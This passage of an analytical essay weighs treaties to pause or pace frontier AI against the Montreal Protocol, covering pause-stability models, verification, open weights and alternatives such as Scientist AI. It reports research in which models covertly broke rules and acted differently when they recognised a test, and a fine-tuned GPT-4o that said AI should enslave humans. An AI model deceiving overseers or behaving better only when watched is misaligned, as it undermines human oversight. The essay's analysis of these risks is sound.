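| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
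| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. An agreement can last longer if it also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. In the example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent, so complying is worth more, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

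Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 31.8. The game stops applying then because a breakout that started later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at month 36, not because cooperation fails. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting at all. At the original cost, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breakout.

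Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the model shows that an agreement can become unstable while both sides are keeping it and neither has changed its goals. This is a serious problem for long pauses, such as the five-year pause for the United States and China proposed in Plan A by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

Computing power would keep growing during a pause, and if the pause collapsed, both sides could use the chips they had accumulated. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, warn that this could start an extremely rapid race. An agreement that also limited the installation of new chips would slow this buildup, though at a higher cost to both economies. Aarne and Petrie propose building devices into AI chips that would prove how their owners had used them or block forbidden uses. Blocking would leave less unrestricted computing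 power for a sudden race, but a country that bypassed the block would gain a larger advantage, because its rival's chips would still be locked.

Several of Gan's assumptions make cooperation look easier than it may be. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but Coe and Vaynman found that inspections can also expose military secrets. If this exposure reduced each country's gain by 0.5, only 1.0 would remain to cover monitoring, and by the same arithmetic the agreement would last less than six months. Gan also assumes that inspectors never falsely report a breakout and that the follower's response window stays fixed at 12 months. If a secret program in the leading country also speeds up as chips accumulate, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

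Deterrence also leaves a large risk. A 32 percent chance of exposure is enough to make cheating worse on average than complying, but a country that cheats anyway will go undetected 68 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

The threat to restart has to be believable too. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. With this figure in Gan's payoffs, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent instead, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so much less that the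 agreement lasts only until month 0.1. An agreement of this kind therefore needs a race to be dangerous enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to restart after a breakout.

One assumption, however, makes an agreement look harder to sustain. Gan treats it as decisive if the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, even though the leader still reaches the most advanced level first in the scenario. If all that matters is reaching the most advanced level first, the follower has little to gain from a breakout.

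The superpowers accepted arms limits when they were roughly equal, but in the model, equality between AI developers shortens the response window. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost. A large lead gives the leader more time to respond but may make the follower less willing to comply. If a race would give the leader 55 percent of the control instead of half, the agreement ends at month 10.8, because the follower gains less from keeping it.

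### Two main players and many outsiders

As in arms control between two rivals, the United States and China each have little opportunity to free ride and one main rival to inspect.

The leading country may still refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie set the value of an equal agreement at 1, and the value of both defeat by the rival and catastrophe at 0. A country gains by breaking the agreement if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning, exceeds 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country would need about a 74 percent chance of winning to gain by cheating. They think rapid detection could keep the chance of winning well below that.

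The same calculation applies to joining. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 by staying out, so it would refuse. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 percent, or if the other country offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

Like most treaty models, these games also leave out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces a presidential election every four years, so its interests may differ from the country's long-term ones. Any five-year pause would include at least one election.

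Other countries become more important the longer a pause lasts. Suppose that in the middle column of the first table there is a 20 percent chance that an outsider overtakes both states while they hold back, leaving each with 0. Mutual restraint is then worth 40 to each state, no more than racing alone, so the agreement no longer enforces itself.

Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. Like the Montreal trade ban, this threat would be credible because an outsider's progress would endanger the members. But both the United States and China would have to take part, or outsiders could buy from whichever country did not. The restriction would also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, and methods for spreading the work over many sites, to make large data centers less necessary. A limit on computing power would have to tighten every few years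 to keep the same limit on capability.

Another possibility, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack the data centers involved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence, but they doubt it would work for long, for the same reasons that chip restrictions would weaken. They also worry that a state could start a war over a mistaken belief about what was happening in a data center.

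Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, would make an agreement harder still. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it, so outsiders could start from the most capable model available instead of building their own. If someone published or stole the leader's best model, the follower would no longer need time to catch up, and a breakout could put it ahead at once.

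An agreement would therefore have to limit the publication of models near the frontier and protect those models from theft. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3 months. But limits on publication would hurt countries that have no frontier developers and depend on free models.

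### Deciding when the purpose is fulfilled

The members of a pacing agreement also have to decide when to relax it. Finke examined the rules for ending several major treaties, including the naval, nuclear, biological weapons, climate and ozone agreements, and found that none specifies how to tell when the treaty has fulfilled its purpose. The rules mostly cover states that want to leave before that happens.

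This omission has done little harm to the Montreal Protocol, since hardly anyone wants to go back to CFCs. It would matter more in an AI agreement, because the benefits states give up may grow every year. A government that fears the limits will never end may refuse to sign, and one that thinks the danger has passed may leave.

It is hard to find a condition for lifting the limits that is both easy to check and closely related to the danger. A fixed date is easy to check, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Members could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but somebody who wanted to prolong the limits could cause one, and stronger models may not behave as well as today's. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could reject its verdict.

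Technical tests have a similar weakness. Finke cites an AI system that nobody fully broke in about 3,000 hours of testing. When its developers opened a challenge to the public, several people fully broke it within five days.

Finke recommends imposing the limits first and giving a new organization five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members still couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. Imposing the limits first would let states act before they had agreed on what counts as safe, but five years is much longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's example.

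A pause shorter than the follower's catch-up time would be more secure, because the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. The members could then renew the pause, but only after checking that nobody had begun a secret program. Each renewal would have to be shorter than the last as chips accumulated.

Partial success in safety research could also make an agreement less stable. Suppose research during a pause lowers the risks in the first table from 6 and 8 percent to 3 and 4 percent. Both states would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each would now gain by breaking out. Monitoring would therefore have to be strictest late in the pause, when the response window is also shortest.

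## Is there a safe substitute for AI capability?

A limit on frontier AI would be much easier to keep if users could get most of what they want from AI in a safer form, as refrigerator owners did when manufacturers gave up CFCs. A pessimist can argue that this is impossible:

1. States accept deep treaties only when they have a substitute for what they give up.
2. What companies and governments want from frontier AI is general capability, the ability to do almost any mental task well.
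3. The danger of frontier AI comes from that same capability.
4. So nothing can provide the service without the danger.
5. A deep treaty on frontier AI is therefore unlikely.

### Testing the premises

The ozone treaty supports the claim that deep treaties need substitutes. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* lists affordable substitutes among the hard-to-duplicate causes of the treaty's success. But the superpowers limited their nuclear forces without a substitute, though most of the limits were shallow. "Only" in the first premise should therefore be "seldom," which also weakens the conclusion.

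It is less obvious that buyers want general capability, since a hospital that wants help reading scans or a bank that wants to catch fraud doesn't need a system that can also write poetry. But general systems have been overtaking specialized ones at the tasks they were built for. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, taking up to three days on some. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limits. Some companies also want AI to replace employees, which requires a system that can move between tasks without supervision.

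The third premise treats several dangers as one. CFCs cool because they boil at convenient temperatures, and they destroy ozone because they contain chlorine, so chemists could remove the chlorine and keep the cooling. Whether AI has a harmful part that developers could remove while keeping its capability depends on the danger.

| Danger | Where it comes from | Could a different kind of AI avoid it? |
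|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Capability combined with goals nobody intended | Perhaps |
| Misuse | Capability in the wrong hands | Only partly, by refusing some requests |
| Domination by a rival | The rival's greater capability | No, because the advantage is what the rival wants |

A model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner to fix can also find it for an attacker. The pessimistic view that capability has no safe substitute is therefore mostly right about misuse and domination. Loss of control is a more open question, because it requires a system to have the wrong goals as well as the ability to pursue them. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that develops safer AI, works on the principle that understanding can be separated from any preference about how the world unfolds. If so, preferences could be removed from AI systems without losing the understanding that makes them useful,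 much as chlorine was removed from refrigerants.

### Reliably aligned systems

The most attractive substitute would be an equally capable system that reliably pursued the goals its developers and users intended, a property researchers call alignment. Developers try to achieve it mainly through training, in which they reward a model for behavior they approve of and teach it written principles. Customers would want such a system even without a treaty, since they don't want an agent that attacks other people's computers.

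An AI model that behaves well in training and testing may not behave well in new situations. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests unlike the training, secret rule-breaking fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the other. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which itself made them behave better, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

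Training can also change a model's behavior more broadly than developers intend. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, including saying that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training examples gave an innocent reason for wanting the flawed code, such as a class on computer security. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write bad code. Training that spread good behavior in the same way would be very useful, but developers don't yet have a reliable method for it.

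Experience outside the laboratory is not reassuring either. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent incidents like the OpenAI swarm, but Amodei reports that similar, though less severe, incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei nevertheless expects an extra year or two of research to help a great deal. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think alignment may take decades to solve. They point out that developers still can't stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, a problem that should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence. Nobody can yet say how much reliable alignment would add to the cost of a model, because no reliable method exists.

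An aligned system would keep nearly all of AI's commercial and military value, which limits how much it could help a treaty. Because it obeys its owner, it would protect everyone from loss of control but leave other countries exposed to the owner. It would also make a race safer, and so make winning one more attractive. A rule allowing only aligned systems would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can test a cylinder of gas for CFCs, but inspectors have no comparable test for whether a model is aligned.

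### Narrow and tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed a different substitute in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would have companies build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties or has less of it. A self-driving car, for example, acts by itself but can only drive. To prevent the dangerous combination, he would cap the computation used to train a system at 10²⁷ operations and also cap the computing power used to run it.

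Some narrow systems perform very well and need little computing power to train. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its training took less than two weeks on a computer that was tiny by frontier AI standards. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known protein structures, and most paid work has no comparable collection. Aguirre accepts that tools would not replace human workers wholesale and considers this an advantage, but companies that hope to save on wages would disagree.

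A general system without autonomy could do much more, but users can add the autonomy themselves with a harness, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology and business writer Thompson (2026) describes building one within about a month with the help of AI agents, a task Thompson found very difficult but possible. A treaty that allowed general models but banned agents would have to control what millions of customers did with those models. Aguirre's caps on computing power avoid some of this problem by limiting how capable the underlying model can be.

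Narrow tools can still be misused. In 2022, researchers at an American drug company reported that they had reversed a setting in software that screened out toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 toxic ones, including the nerve agent VX. Armed forces can also use narrow AI for many tasks, such as recognizing targets or intercepting missiles. With only narrow AI, they would lose the general advantage of faster research and planning, and would accept this only if their rivals lost it too.

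### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, wants general AI without agency, meaning AI that doesn't pursue goals by acting on the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without goals of its own. It could help researchers, check the actions of other AI systems, and help build safer superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery doesn't need an agent, because a system that predicts well enough can also help people choose the most informative experiment.

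The design centers on a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate established facts from claims, so a threat in an email, for example, appears only as a record that somebody wrote it. The Predictor therefore learns to explain why people make threats rather than to make threats itself.

The training also never rewards a prediction based on what happens after it is released. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem this avoids with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A system trained only on a fixed set of past data gains nothing by making its own predictions come true.

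Separate software decides whether to release each answer. Suppose a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives the recipe a 55 percent chance of working. The software uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of harm with and without this answer. In LawZero's example, the chance of harm with the answer is 30 percent. If it were 1 percent without the answer (an illustrative figure), releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the software would withhold it.

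Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group all possible Predictors by how closely they match the ideal one. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share, then

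probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and *C* to be modest because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

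The design is also incomplete. The 2026 paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. This gap affects cost as well as safety, since someone would have to sort an enormous amount of text. The safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

LawZero claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, so users would not have to trade one for the other. This may be true of predictions, but the leading companies are building agents because customers want AI to do the work, not just advise on it. LawZero is still researching how to add agency safely.

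The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models, with a full alternative to ChatGPT or Claude only a later possibility. A guardrail is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney than a new source of power. A good one would be valuable, and companies might accept it more readily than a replacement for their models. But a government that wanted AI for cyberattacks would presumably switch the guardrail off. Governments could also gain an advantage over their rivals by using the Predictor to design weapons, without needing an agent.

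### Could a treaty call forth its own substitute?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that CFCs had no complete substitute in 1987 either. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* points out that the Montreal system set goals that were initially out of reach but never demanded the impossible. It allowed small, temporary exemptions for essential uses, and an impartial technical body reviewed those exemptions.

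A pacing treaty could create a similar incentive. If a company could train its next model only after showing that the current one was aligned, it would need alignment research to earn revenue from the next model. A halt with no clear end gives companies less reason to invest in this research, because they can't tell whether success would ever earn them money, so governments would have to fund more of it.

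But alignment research would have to become more like the search for new coolants. Chemists in 1987 had a list of promising molecules and could estimate how much ozone each would destroy before anyone built a factory. Alignment researchers would need tests that a dangerous model could not pass by recognizing that it was being tested, and methods that still worked on models much more capable than those they had studied. The methods would also have to be cheap enough for a rival to adopt. The 2025 evidence on how much training can improve behavior in tests is encouraging, but the evidence on whether those tests can be trusted is much less so.

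The research would also have to succeed while the agreement lasted. In Gan's example, cooperation held for about 19 months. Amodei's year or two might just fit within that period, but the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind would not.

Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, because an AI capable enough to solve the problem may also be too capable to trust.

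Better safety research might not stop a race by itself, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk rises steadily the further capability goes past the safe level, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability can. For the race to stop, each firm would still need to expect the others to hold back.

A treaty could also lead companies to adopt a harmful substitute, as the Montreal Protocol did with HFCs. A treaty that required models to pass an alignment test would reward companies for passing it, even if their models weren't safe.

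### The AI industry compared with the CFC industry

In a thread by Dlal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter dismissed the Montreal Protocol as an exceptionally easy case because the industry was concentrated and substitution was simple. Another replied that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of companies at the frontier, all in one country.

Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

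The supply of chips is even more concentrated. In 2025, analysts usually estimated that Nvidia had at least 80 percent of AI chip sales, although Google and Amazon design their own chips. The research firm TrendForce estimated that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in mid-2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

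The two industries have very different finances. *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), by 鲍, reports that investors discussed leaked figures for Anthropic on an American podcast in October 2026. The table's AI column uses those figures.

| | CFCs in the 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | About $2 billion a year worldwide | $16.8 billion in one quarter for Anthropic alone |
| Share of a leading firm's revenue | 2 percent (DuPont) | Nearly all (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
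| Profitability | Thin margins | 85 percent adjusted gross margin (Anthropic) |
| Growth | Prices rose no faster than inflation | Existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier (Anthropic) |
| Substitute | Known molecules, some years from mass production | No proven equivalent |

The AI industry's concentration makes it easier to bring the companies together and track their chips, but it doesn't give them a reason to slow the growth of almost their entire business.

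Chip companies have even less to gain from limits on computing power, because they would sell fewer chips. But a mild limit might not hurt them soon. The investor Ben Horowitz said on the same podcast that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected shortages to last beyond the end of 2028. As long as every chip has a buyer waiting, a limit on some uses would mostly change who buys the chips.

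### Would the leading firms gain from limits?

DuPont hoped to sell an expensive replacement. AI companies have none to sell, but critics think they would profit from limits in other ways. *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that the companies can't make it costly for customers to switch to a rival, so they would like to eliminate the competition instead. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) adds that the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and have protection from China.

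Thompson considers Amodei's concern about safety sincere, but thinks pacing would also solve business problems that rapid progress has created. One is that customers may not stay loyal to any model. Microsoft, for example, now runs its AI products on a harness that can switch between OpenAI's, Anthropic's and other companies' models. AI developers whose customers can switch this easily have to keep spending on better models just to keep them.

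A limit on development spending could make AI companies more profitable. Suppose a company takes in 100, spends 15 on serving customers and 74 on developing new models, and makes a profit of 11. (The margins match the leaked Anthropic figures, but the split of the remaining costs is illustrative.) If a treaty made the company and all its rivals halve their development spending, and sales stayed the same, its profit would rise to 48. The treaty would reduce its profit only if sales were more than about 44 percent lower than they would have been without it.

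For a company whose customers are spending nine times as much as a year ago, a delay could easily reduce sales by that much. The effect depends on whether the growth comes from better models or from customers finding more uses for existing ones. Thompson's own experience suggests there is plenty left to do with existing ones. If he is typical, the leading companies could keep growing for some time under a limit, and the critics' suspicion is reasonable.

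Doctorow also doubts that companies building AI on this scale can ever be profitable. If he is right, a moratorium would in effect rescue them. The leaked figures count against this for Anthropic, which reportedly had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent and was generating cash. Karpf notes that the company had two profitable quarters in a row. These are early results from one company, and "adjusted" margins usually leave out some real costs.

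The danger may be real even if the companies would gain. DuPont profited from supporting a treaty that the world needed. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." This gives companies a reason to accept pacing, but it is also what the critics complain about.

The rules would largely determine who gained. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. Requiring every developer to have an expensive license would instead favor large companies, which could afford it more easily than new ones. Noah (2026) therefore argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

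A treaty that required proof of alignment would come closest to putting an AI company in DuPont's position. A company that was better at alignment than its competitors could then sell its models when they could not sell theirs. Amodei says Anthropic has always wanted AI companies to compete on safety. However, no company can yet prove that its models are aligned.

### A treaty that does without a substitute

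Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that doesn't depend on a safe substitute existing. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, but would let people keep using existing AI. The main rules depend on how many calculations a company uses to train a model.

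| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Narrow systems, such as self-driving cars | Allowed, through explicit exceptions |
| Research toward superintelligence | Forbidden |
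| More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect many universities and medium-sized companies.

The ban on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they regret it. They explain that without it, better algorithms would make the limits on computing power ineffective. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer,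 the design behind most current language models, is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments might also abuse the powers it gave them. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable. Judged by the standards of the earlier treaties, their case relies almost entirely on perceived vulnerability to outweigh a very high abatement cost. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

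Countries outside the leading group would get something in return, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This resembles the bargain American allies accepted when they gave up nuclear weapons. Countries that still refused could face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and possibly action to disrupt their projects.

The restrictions could end once alignment research had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that its methods worked, among other conditions. The agreement is therefore partly a way to gain time to develop the first kind of substitute, a reliably aligned system.

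In one respect, the draft would take less away from users than the Montreal Protocol did. The Protocol cut off the supply of new CFCs, which users depended on, whereas a halt would deprive AI users only of improvements they don't yet have. But investors have already paid for those improvements. In October 2026, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock market value of about $2 trillion, roughly 30 times its annualized third-quarter sales. That valuation makes little sense unless buyers expect the company to grow much more.

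The permission to keep running existing models may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a halt had to come before anyone trained a system that could do much of AI research by itself. After that, governments would have to control how people used models as well as limit training. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, a treaty that starts now might have to restrict services that customers already pay for.
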